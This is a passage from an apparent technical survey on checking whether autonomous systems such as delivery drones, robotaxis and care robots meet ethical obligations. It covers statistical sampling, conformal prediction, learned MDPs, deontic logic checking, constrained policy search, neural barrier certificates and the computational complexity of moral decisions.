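An engineer who tolerates a probability δ of drawing a misleading sample makes the right-hand side no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives

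$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most ε = 0.01 with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs, regardless of the number of states. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a shield for learning agents, uses the same bound to estimate the risk of an action over the next H steps. Checking one run takes time proportional to H, and many computers can share the runs. If a simulated flight takes a second, one processor finishes all 18,400 in about five hours, whereas the exhaustive check of the coarse quadrotor model would have taken over 1,600 years.

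Halving ε to make the estimate more precise quadruples the number of runs, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 to raise confidence only doubles it. Hoeffding's bound applies to every p, including the hardest case near one half, so it overstates the number of runs needed when p is small. An exact binomial test usually needs only about 400 flights to show that the long route's 2 percent risk is below the limit of 0.05.

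Sampling can sometimes show whether the drone has a duty at all. In Expected Act Utilitarianism, the duty depends on which policy has the higher expected reward, which is an average. With a penalty of 10 for entering the playground, about 900 simulated flights on each route are enough to show that the long route is better. Sampling works poorly for Dominance Act Utilitarianism, because its duties depend on the best and worst history of each action, and there may always be a worse history than any in the sample. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* similarly reports that an engineer can fix the sample size in advance for formulas that contain only averages, but not for those that contain a maximum or minimum.

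Duties that apply after a breach also take a lot of work to check statistically. "If the drone crosses the playground, it sounds its siren" can be tested only on flights that cross. If 2 percent of flights do, collecting 18,400 crossings takes about 920,000 flights. A simulator that can save its state avoids most of this work by starting each run at the moment of the breach, but the engineer must then choose starting states that are representative of real breaches.

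### Conformal prediction

A count of crossings treats a flight that misses the playground by one metre like a flight that misses it by 200. Conformal prediction uses the margin as well. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend it for autonomous systems with learned components, which are usually too complex for exhaustive methods. For the drone, it works like this:

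1. The engineer records K calibration runs, independent of one another and flown under the same conditions as the flights she wants to certify. Say K is 19.
2. She gives each run a score, with higher scores for worse runs. For a formula in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for continuous signals, she can use the robustness value with its sign reversed. As *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) explains, this value is positive if the run satisfies the formula, and its size measures by how much. For "always outside the playground", it can be the drone's smallest distance from the boundary, negative if the drone goes inside.
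3. She picks a failure probability δ, say 0.1, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is position 18.
4. She can now state that the next run's score will be no higher than this one with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the drone strayed over the playground on the worst of the 19 flights and stayed 31 metres away on the second worst. The eighteenth score is −31, so the next flight will stay at least 31 metres away with probability at least 90 percent.

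If all 20 flights come from the same conditions, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from best to worst. It exceeds the 31-metre bound only if it is one of the two worst, which has a 2 in 20 chance. As *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out, this proof assumes nothing about the learned model or how its errors are distributed.

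Nineteen flights give a weaker guarantee than 18,400 because the 90 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as over later flights. An engineer who happens to record 19 calm flights gets a bound that is too optimistic, and then applies it to every flight that follows. According to a formula from Lindemann and colleagues, about one calibration set in twelve would produce a bound that holds for fewer than 80 percent of later flights.

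They also describe corrections for this. Suppose the engineer wants 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of later flights will stay within the bound from her own calibration set. The simplest correction, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 15,000 runs. An exact calculation requires about 300 if she uses the worst score as the bound.

### Two uses in aircraft

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for test pilots. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot of an aircraft with partly unknown aerodynamics pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Feldman and colleagues sampled random aircraft until they had 50 unsafe flights. They used a linear model to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and computed a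 score by comparing that prediction with the nearest unsafe and safe examples. They then used conformal prediction to set the alarm's threshold.

They repeated this with ten sets of data and tested the alarms on 500 flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alarm stayed below their chosen limit, as the theory predicts. But a quarter of a second is roughly a human reaction time. With 50 unsafe flights, the method also can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. It needs data from failures, which are harmless in a simulator. Collecting the same data with real aircraft would mean flying 50 unsafe manoeuvres.

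*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) applies the method to a camera system that guides an aircraft to a fuel hose. The researchers took 481 calibration samples from seven runs and aimed for 90 percent coverage. On a held-out flight, the system's position errors stayed within margins of 8 to 12 centimetres in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6 percent. They acknowledge that samples from one run aren't independent and that the held-out flight used a different controller, so the theorem's main condition fails. The result is therefore good evidence about that flight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same coverage on the next one.

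The 90 percent also applies to single moments, and the errors exceeded the margins at 74 of them. For a duty that must hold throughout a flight, an engineer has to give each flight a single score. Seven runs would then be too few for a 90 percent guarantee, because the lowest possible δ with seven scores is 1 in 8.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a system has completed n runs without a failure. If its true failure probability were p, a record this clean would have probability (1−p)ⁿ. To rule out p with 95 percent confidence, the engineer needs this to be at most 0.05, which gives

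$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A limit of 0.05 takes 59 clean flights. A limit of one in a million takes three million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to driving. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive, all at 95 percent confidence.

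| What the miles should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

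Fleets have since grown much faster than that. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the smallest figure for deaths. Its cars had been in about 180 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, compared with about 1,020 expected for average human drivers on comparable streets. They had been in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, and had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo still reports no separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

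The gap showed up clearly because it is wide. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles assumes a fleet that is only 20 percent better than human drivers. If a fleet's death rate were 80 percent lower than the human rate, fewer than 600 million miles would usually be enough to show that it was lower, and Waymo has driven nearly half that distance. Their conclusion about testing before release still stands, though, because Waymo collected most of its miles while running a taxi service. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

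The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers'. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher. According to the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

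Kalra and Paddock also assumed that nothing was known about a car except its mileage. In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited the problem replied that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have. Suppose they are 90 percent sure before release that the car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and think that otherwise it would be twice as high. About 70 million miles without a death, a quarter of the distance in the table, would then raise their confidence to 95 percent, though that figure would be too high if they were overconfident to begin with. A proof about the car's planner could supply part of the initial confidence.

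### Making rare failures common

In a simulator, an engineer can make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate for that change, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a violent gust hits one flight in 100,000, and the drone crosses the playground on 30 percent of those flights and on no others. The risk is then 3 in a million per flight, and measuring it to within 15 percent takes nearly 60 million ordinary runs.

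Instead, she programs the gust into half of her runs. She weights each of these runs by the gust's real probability divided by its simulated one, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have the gust and about 150 of those cross. The estimate is 150 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is again 3 in a million, and it is about as precise as the estimate from the 60 million runs.

The saving in runs depends on knowing what causes the failure and how often that cause occurs. If the drone also crosses when low sun blinds its camera, and she hasn't made low sun more frequent, 1,000 runs will probably miss those crossings. The estimate will then be too low, and nothing in the results will show it. The method is also of little use for a fleet on real roads, where nobody can make gusts more frequent.

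Falsification looks for a failure without trying to measure its probability. An optimiser varies the wind and the starting conditions, using the robustness value to keep changes that bring the drone closer to the playground, until the drone crosses or time runs out. A single crossing disproves "the drone never crosses", and finding one with random runs may take millions of them. It doesn't disprove "the drone crosses with probability at most 0.05", and an unsuccessful search proves neither statement. Falsification can also help importance sampling by finding the low sun, which importance sampling should then make more frequent.

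### An average over people and situations

After the drone crosses the playground in 2 percent of 18,400 runs, its engineer can claim that another flight drawn from the same mix of conditions has a 1 to 3 percent probability of crossing it. The procedure she used to calculate this range gives a wrong range at most 5 percent of the time. The claim covers the mix of conditions in her sample as a whole, not each condition separately, and the mix in service may differ.

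Suppose that one flight in ten meets a strong wind and that all the crossings happen on those flights. The risk is then 20 percent in a strong wind and zero otherwise. If the wind usually picks up at lunchtime, when the children are outside, they face a risk close to 20 percent. The rule against flying over the playground exists to protect them, so a low risk in the morning, when the playground is empty, does not make up for a high risk at lunchtime.

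A proof can have the same weakness. PCTL model checking gave 2 percent for the long route, but this was also an average over the wind, because the model had no separate state for a windy day. A proof that the drone avoids the playground on every path does not have this weakness, because it covers every windy lunchtime in the model.

Average figures can also miss a violation completely. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's cars had driven past stopped buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out, and most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had installed a software fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no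 collisions, so none of these incidents affects the crash rate.

Sampling could have measured compliance with this rule directly. If every encounter with a stopped bus counts as a run, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the cars break the rule less than once in a thousand. But someone first has to write the rule as a separate formula. The count also has to restart after any software change that affects compliance, whereas Waymo's published totals combine many software versions.

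Sampling each situation separately avoids the problem with averages but can require millions of flights. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite list of possible inputs. The engineer could list ten wind strengths, eight wind directions, twelve hours of the day and twenty playgrounds, which gives 19,200 combinations. At 59 clean flights each, she would need about 1.1 million flights. Some dangerous combinations would still pass by luck, and keeping the chance of even one doing so below 5 percent would take about 250 flights per combination, or 4.8 million in total.

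A simulator can manage that, but each new condition multiplies the total, just as each new variable multiplied the number of states in a model. A real delivery service will never fly in most combinations of conditions. To estimate the risk in those, the engineer needs a model to infer the risk in one wind from flights in another.

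## The case for learning a model from data and verifying it

A model built from recorded flights allows that inference. The drone logs where it was, what it did and where it ended up a moment later, and a program turns the log into a Markov decision process (MDP). The log captures effects that are hard to write by hand, such as how far a crosswind pushes the drone. A model checker then computes exactly what follows from the MDP, without further sampling, and provides a guarantee about everything the model can do.

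Counting whole flights ignores much of the data in the log. Suppose the drone crosses the playground only when three steps in a row go wrong, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The risk is then 1 in a million per flight, and measuring it to within about 35 percent by counting crossings takes over 30 million flights. With a model, observing each step about 10,000 times is enough to estimate its probability of going wrong to within 20 percent. The model checker multiplies the three estimates to get the overall risk, also to within about 35 percent. The observations of the three steps can come from different flights. This works only if what happens next depends on the drone's current state and not on how it got there, which every MDP assumes.

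The size of the model also depends on the log, not the number of variables. A log of 50,000 recorded moments gives a model with at most 50,000 states, even for a quadrotor, because the model leaves out states that no flight ever enters.

### From a log to a model

The 50,000-state model of a cart that balances a pole came from a method by Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*. Each entry in the log contains a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. A program compiles the log as follows:

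1. Every "next state" in the log becomes a state of the model.
2. For each state and action, the program looks up the k entries with the same action whose starting states are most similar.
3. The model moves to the next state of each of these k neighbours with probability 1/k.
4. The reward is the neighbours' average reward, minus a penalty for being far away from them.

In symbols, the reward for taking action a in state s is

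$$\tilde R(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in kNN(s,a)} \big(r_i - C\, d_i\big),$$

where rᵢ is the reward in entry i, dᵢ is the distance to that entry, and C sets the size of the penalty. To predict what happens if the drone flies north from a certain spot in a certain wind, the program might find the five most similar moments at which it flew north. If a gust pushed it over the playground in one of them, the model gives that outcome a probability of 20 percent.

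The penalty matters because a planner looks for the highest reward, and may find it where the model is wrong for lack of data. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on the same balancing problem, the cart-pole. With 100,000 log entries and no penalty, the resulting policies were extremely poor. With a huge penalty, the policy closely followed the logged behavior, which worked only if a good controller had produced the log. Between these extremes, the exact size of the penalty hardly mattered over a wide range.

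They also prove a lower bound on how well the model's best policy performs in the real environment. With five neighbours and 95 percent confidence, the loss it allows is larger than the highest value in the model, so the bound is useless at that setting. The bound also concerns reward, not the probability of breaking a rule.

The method can handle camera images if a neural network first turns each image into a short list of numbers. Shrestha and colleagues did this for eight Atari games, with logs of up to 2.5 million entries. They ran the planning step on a graphics processor, which handled models with millions of states and ran 20 to 1,000 times faster than an ordinary serial program.

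### Obligations of an action and of a policy

Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU) derives obligations from such a model. It keeps the tree of moments and histories from Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU) but changes what counts as a best action. The quality of an action K at moment m is

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} Pr(m'\mid m)\,\max_{K'} Q(K'),$$

where m′ ranges over the moments that may follow K, and K′ over the actions available there. In words, it is the average value of what K leads to, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The optimal actions are those of the highest quality. As in DAU, the agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

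Duties based on averages are less fragile. The sheltered drone lost its duty in DAU because of a single short flight worth 7.5, but it keeps that duty in EAU as long as the long route is better on average.

The formula A can also be a bound on a probability, written in PCTL. No action available to the unsheltered drone guarantees that it stays off the playground, but an action may well guarantee that the risk of it failing to do so is at most 5 percent. Similarly, a car on a highway can have a duty to keep its risk of collision below a limit, once the model assigns probabilities to other drivers' actions.

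The 2022 version of the logic had an awkward gap, because it took only the next action into account. Take the drone with a penalty of 10 for entering the playground. Its best action at the depot is the long route, but half the time it has to turn back, and nothing in the definition stops it from taking the short route on its second attempt. Its risk could therefore be as high as

$$0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.11,$$

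so it has no duty to keep the risk below 0.05. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas closed the gap in 2024 with a strategic "ought", which they adapted from Horty:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ s\text{-}stit: A]\ \text{ holds at } m \iff H_{m,\pi} \subseteq |A|_m \ \text{ for every optimal policy } \pi$$

Here H contains the histories that can still happen if the agent follows the policy π from m onwards. The drone's optimal policy takes the long route every time, which brings the risk down to 0.02, so the drone does have the strategic obligation.

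Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that under the original "ought", an agent can never have a duty to ensure both something and its opposite as separate obligations, and that two agents' duties can't conflict in this way either. This is convenient for a designer, but it means expected value has settled any dilemma before the logic is applied.

### How the checker works

The checker takes an MDP, a starting state and a strategic obligation. It begins with value iteration, which finds the best policy by repeatedly updating an estimate of each state's value. For the drone at the depot, with a penalty of 10 and all estimates starting at zero, the rounds go like this:

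| Round | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 6.83 |
| 3 | 7.02 | 7.56 |
| 4 | 7.02 | 7.80 |
| Limit | 7.02 | 8.00 |

The short route looks better for two rounds, because the estimates don't yet include the value of a second attempt after turning back.

The checker then deletes every action that isn't part of the best policy, which leaves a Markov chain. Finally, it passes the chain and the PCTL formula to Storm. For the drone, Storm confirms that the risk of 0.02 is below 0.05.

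This takes less work than checking an obligation in DAU. The DAU algorithm needs the best and worst value of each first action, and then checks a separate copy of the automaton for each action that remains, with all later choices still open. Value iteration computes the averages for all actions in all states together, which leaves only one chain to check. The formulas also take less work to check. Checking a deadline of 50 steps takes about 50 rounds of arithmetic, while the bound for DAU contains a factor of 2⁵⁰.

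Duties that apply after a breach also become easier to check, because the checker can start in the state that the breach leads to instead of unrolling the events before it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this with a drone on a small grid. The drone ought to move to a checkpoint, but the wind may push it north instead. They forced the drone north, ran the check from there, and confirmed that the drone then ought to return to its starting cell with probability at least 0.6, so that it could try again.

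### The cart-pole experiment

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked a cart-pole model built from the recorded trajectories of a controller that acted at random. The model had 5 possible outcomes for each action. They divided the ranges of the pole's angle and the cart's position into fifths and labelled each state by the fifths it fell in. They wrote 20 PCTL formulas, such as "with probability at least 0.2, the pole eventually tilts into one of the outermost fifths" and "with probability at least 0.1, the pole always stays in the middle fifth".

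They asked two questions about each formula. One was whether the cart has some policy that ensures it, and the other was whether the cart ought to ensure it. They list times for seven of the formulas:

| Question | Time per formula |
|---|---|
| Does some policy ensure it? | 47 to 63 seconds |
| Ought the cart to ensure it? | 21 to 25 seconds |

Checking "ought" took less time than checking "can", probably because deleting the other actions had reduced the model from over 3 million transitions to fewer than 200,000 before Storm started.

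The computer was a laptop with a 2011 Intel i7-2620M processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. If the time grows in proportion to the number of states, the same laptop would need about 40 minutes for 5 million states. A modern laptop would be much faster, and an engineer checking 20 obligations needs to run value iteration only once. So checking is unlikely to be the bottleneck for a model of a few million states.

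The experiment provides much less evidence about how complicated a machine the method can handle. The cart-pole has only four variables, few enough that a plain grid of about the same size as the compiled model would work. Compiling a model from data should help with twelve variables, where a grid is impractical, but the log would have to be far larger before most states had close neighbours. The formulas also had no ethical content, since letting a pole tilt doesn't wrong anyone. The published table gives times but no verdicts, so a reader can't tell which of these duties the cart has.

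### Changing a policy until it complies

When the best policy breaks an obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy directly, rather than adjusting the rewards and hoping that the resulting policy complies. They test this on another version of the hospital drone, which moves on a small grid. In each cell the drone can try to move up, down, left or right. It succeeds 70 percent of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes it in one of the other directions. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses one in every other cell. The fastest route runs past a playground, and avoiding it makes the trip almost twice as long.

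The obligation is to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, and a crossing counts fully whenever it happens. The usual constraint in reinforcement learning instead limits an expected cost and gives less weight to later costs.

The policy consists of 64 numbers, the probabilities of each of the 4 actions in 16 cells. An existing algorithm computes how a small change in each number would affect the chance of avoiding the playground, and a similar calculation gives the effect on expected reward. Each set of effects is a gradient, a direction in which to move the policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared three ways of searching:

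- A line search mixes the policy with the highest reward and the policy with the lowest risk in different proportions, and takes the best mixture that meets the obligation.
- The average gradient moves the policy in a direction halfway between more reward and less risk.
- The alternating gradient reduces risk until the policy meets the obligation, then increases reward until it no longer does, and so on.

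| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The line search was disappointing because mixing the two policies at first lowered both reward and safety, and the best mixture that met the obligation was the safest policy, unmixed. The alternating gradient did better because it used all of the 25 percent risk that the obligation allows. But its policies hover around the threshold, and some are slightly below it, so a designer has to stop at one that passes and confirm it with the checker.

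The drone earns about 15 percent less reward when it complies. The designer can read this reduction directly from the results, which is harder to do after adjusting a penalty by trial and error.

Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024), in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that one gradient takes about 0.3 seconds, so the roughly 300 updates take a minute and a half. They suggest that a drone could adapt while in service if its obligations don't change often. That seems reasonable with 64 numbers to adjust, but the cart-pole model has 750,000, one for each action in each state, and the method hasn't been shown to work at that size. Encouragingly, the search on the small grid usually succeeded even when it changed only a few of the numbers at each step.

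An obligation with an exception caused an unexpected problem. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered letting the drone fly over the playground if it had first stopped at a checkpoint for a cargo inspection. The policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, while avoiding the playground earned almost 120. The drone chooses its action based only on its current cell, so its choice can't depend on whether it has already passed inspection. Adding "inspected" or "not inspected" to each state would solve this but double the model's size.

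### When the shield comes off

The designer knew all the rewards in these drone tests, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried the alternating gradient on agents that had to discover the rewards by exploring. They generated 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten walls, ten pits, ten coins and a goal. Coins were worth 5 points, but the agent had an obligation to avoid all of them with probability above 0.75, a rule chosen only because it conflicts with earning reward. A shield enforced the obligation during exploration.

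When the agents learned from reward alone, the shield kept them from ever breaking the rule, but they hadn't learned to avoid coins. Without the shield, the average probability that their policies complied fell below 0.2. A manufacturer who observed such an agent only with its shield on would see no violations and might conclude that the shield was no longer necessary.

The agents' own policies improved with the alternating gradient, but their average probability of compliance levelled off below the threshold. This doesn't quite support Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's conclusion that a designer could remove the shield at runtime to save computation. A designer should first check each finished policy, which is easy on a grid with 144 cells.

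### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas want a guarantee about the search itself. Their algorithm handles policies that pick one definite action in each state, and starts from a policy that meets the obligation. It then goes through the states one at a time:

1. For each available action, it computes the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
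2. It discards actions for which this probability is below the required threshold.
3. Among the remaining actions, it picks the one with the highest expected reward, and changes the policy if this is an improvement.

The algorithm stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing. They prove that it always stops, that the final policy meets the obligation, and that no permitted change in a single state can improve that policy.

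The proof has a gap because its second step tests the threshold in the state where the action changes, while the obligation concerns the starting state. Suppose a drone must reach the hospital with probability at least 0.5. Its only first move takes it to a relay station half the time and ends the flight otherwise. From the station, one action always reaches the hospital, and another reaches it with probability 0.6 but earns a higher reward. The algorithm accepts the second action because 0.6 is above 0.5, but the probability of reaching the hospital from the start then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Testing the threshold at the starting state after each proposed change closes the gap. The rest of the proof then works because there are finitely many policies and each change improves on the previous policy.

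Even the repaired theorem guarantees only a local optimum, which can be far from the best policy. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two MDPs, one with four states and one with six, both small enough to find the optimum by trying every policy. The algorithm found the optimum on the smaller MDP, but on the larger one, for one of the two obligations they tried, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26 when the best policy had a value of 79.

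Choosing a random permitted action some of the time can help the algorithm escape a local optimum. It still gets stuck if there is too little randomness, and it never settles if there is too much. For the harder of the two obligations, the algorithm reached the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs at the best setting. Each test took less than a fifth of a second, but the model had only six states, too few to show how the algorithm would behave on a realistic one. With 50,000 states, nobody could try every policy to find out how far the reward at a local optimum fell below the best possible.

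### Finding duties that nobody wrote down

So far, the designer has known which obligation to check, but a system that learns from data may acquire others that the designer would never think to check. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a nurse robot whose designer confirms that it ought to help its patient, then discovers that it also has an obligation to speed away afterwards in at least 40 percent of cases.

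Listing all of a system's obligations doesn't help, because there can be over 100,000 short formulas alone, and most are trivial. One randomly generated formula concerned the probability that an agent stays inside a wall until it falls off a cliff. A tool built in 2022 therefore learns what a particular designer finds interesting. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of effort to evaluate, which in this case is the designer's opinion.

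The designer first scores ten random obligations from 0 to 100. A statistical model learns to predict her scores from the similarity between formulas. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising formulas, then proposes one that she might rate highly. The model checker confirms that the system has this obligation, the designer scores it, and the cycle repeats 20 times. The tool finally generates ten obligations that it predicts she will like.

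Four graduate students who knew formal logic tried it on a small grid with a goal and a cliff. Each then scored ten obligations from the tool mixed with ten random ones. The tool's obligations averaged 66, and the random ones averaged 13. Nineteen of the 20 formulas in the students' top quarters came from the tool.

The study had only four participants, and the grid had no ethical content. The predictions were also good only at telling interesting formulas from dull ones. They correlated well with the students' scores over all formulas (0.77), but weakly among the tool's own formulas (0.16). High-scoring formulas weren't always informative either. One student liked an obligation to reach the goal with a probability above 0.6, even though it held whatever the agent did first. The strategic "ought", introduced two years later, would probably make such results more informative because it takes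 the agent's later actions into account.

### Certificates that a network proposes and a solver checks

In all these methods, the guarantee is only as good as the model, and a bad log produces a bad model. In another line of work, a neural network learns the proof and a separate program checks it against the system's equations, so the learning can't weaken the guarantee.

The proof takes the form of a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. It has to be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is zero or more, the system must have some control u that satisfies

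$$\frac{dB}{dt}(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As B approaches zero, this condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly, so a system that starts with B at zero or above and keeps choosing such controls never enters an unsafe state.

For a drone flying straight at the playground, an engineer can write B by hand as the distance left minus the distance it needs to stop:

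$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where v is its speed and a its strongest braking. Under full braking the two distances shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant and the condition holds. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone must start to brake at least 10 metres away. The argument covers every distance and speed at once, needs no grid, and has no time limit.

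With wind and twelve variables, the formula is too hard to guess, so engineers train a neural network to find one. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the network on sample states and then verify the conditions over the whole state space. If the check fails at some state, engineers can add that state to the training data. Some researchers also shrink the trained network to make it easier to verify.

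The check is necessary because the networks are often wrong. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, tested 24 of them and showed that seven weren't valid barriers. Their method examines only the places where B is zero, since a system can't become unsafe without passing through one of them. It still slows down sharply as variables are added. These are their times for networks with one hidden layer, all of which passed:

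| Variables | Neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 32 | 5 seconds |
| 4 (linear system) | 32 | 88 seconds |
| 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours |

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) handles larger networks by replacing the exact conditions with simpler linear bounds. Where the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the program splits the region in two and tries again. On the two problems that an older solver could also finish, the program took 2 and 6 seconds, while the solver took 11 and 30 minutes. It verified a network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under three minutes. However, none of the systems tested had more than four variables. The one with four, a cart-pole, took 36 minutes and 3 million regions, and the property verified was only that the cart stays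 within two metres of the centre.

A learned proof for the cart-pole needed far more regions than the learned model had states, and took longer to check. But it covers continuous motion and every state in the chosen range, not just those in a log.

Neither of these papers deals with obligations. The kind of barrier that Vertovec and colleagues check shows that a system *can* stay safe, and a barrier for a fixed controller shows that it *will*. To show that a drone *ought* to avoid the playground, an engineer would have to find its best policy and then certify what that policy guarantees. For a bound like "at most 5 percent", she would also need a probabilistic barrier, since the drone sometimes crosses the playground even on its best route.

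She would also need the drone's equations of motion, which she often lacks. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) addresses that case. Without known equations, a certificate has to rely on recorded behaviour, as the cart-pole model did.

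## The case that formalising the ethics is the harder limit

All the methods so far start from a formula that somebody has already written. Even if a checker could test any formula against any model instantly, an engineer would still have to define reckless driving before checking for it. Some critics therefore think that faster computation addresses the wrong obstacle. They argue that moral decisions can be too hard to compute in any case, and that the words in moral rules lack the exact meanings a formula needs.

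### Moral theories as computational problems

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) turns the demands of three families of moral theory into computational problems and surveys how hard they are. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its outcome. In the simplest version of the problem, a robot chooses among n actions, and an oracle (a hypothetical procedure that is always right) gives the moral value of each outcome. The robot finds the best action by querying the oracle n times.

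The trouble starts when actions combine. Suppose a care robot can give its patient a prescribed sedative, run her a bath, open a window and phone her daughter. The sedative is good for her and so is the bath, but a bath after the sedative could drown her. The argument that this problem is hard then runs as follows:

1. A plan includes or leaves out each action, so n actions give 2ⁿ − 1 plans with at least one action.
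2. The value of one plan reveals nothing certain about another, because any new combination may contain an interaction like the one between the sedative and the bath.
3. Suppose the robot has asked about every plan except one. The missing plan might still be the best, and the oracle's answers about the others would have been the same.
4. A robot that must always find the best plan therefore has to ask about all of them.

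This argument counts questions rather than computing steps, so it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about algorithms. The order of the actions can matter too, since a bath is harmless if it comes before the sedative. If order is ignored, four actions give 15 plans and ten give 1,023, but if order matters, the totals rise to 64 and nearly ten million.

A real robot has no oracle, so it also has to predict outcomes. The table gives some of the results Stenseke collects. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

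| Moral task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict outcomes in an arbitrary network of causes | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Act as well as possible on partial information, for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with no last step | undecidable |
| Check a plan against fixed duties | time proportional to the input |
| Find stable strategies for a group with the greatest joint benefit | NP-hard |
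| Decide whether a formula in one fragment of stit logic can ever be true | undecidable |
| Learn the best linear rule from noisy examples | NP-hard |

A robot can look up a duty of the form "if X, do Y" almost instantly, but somebody has to establish beforehand that the robot recognises X reliably and that Y is right in every instance of X. Duties that depend on what other people will do are much harder to apply. If a car considers four possible models of the other drivers, who are themselves predicting the car, and reasons four levels deep, it has to solve 256 separate problems with partial information.

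Virtue ethics is about character, so Stenseke analyses only one part of it, learning from experience. A standard formula gives the number of examples that are enough to learn a rule:

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

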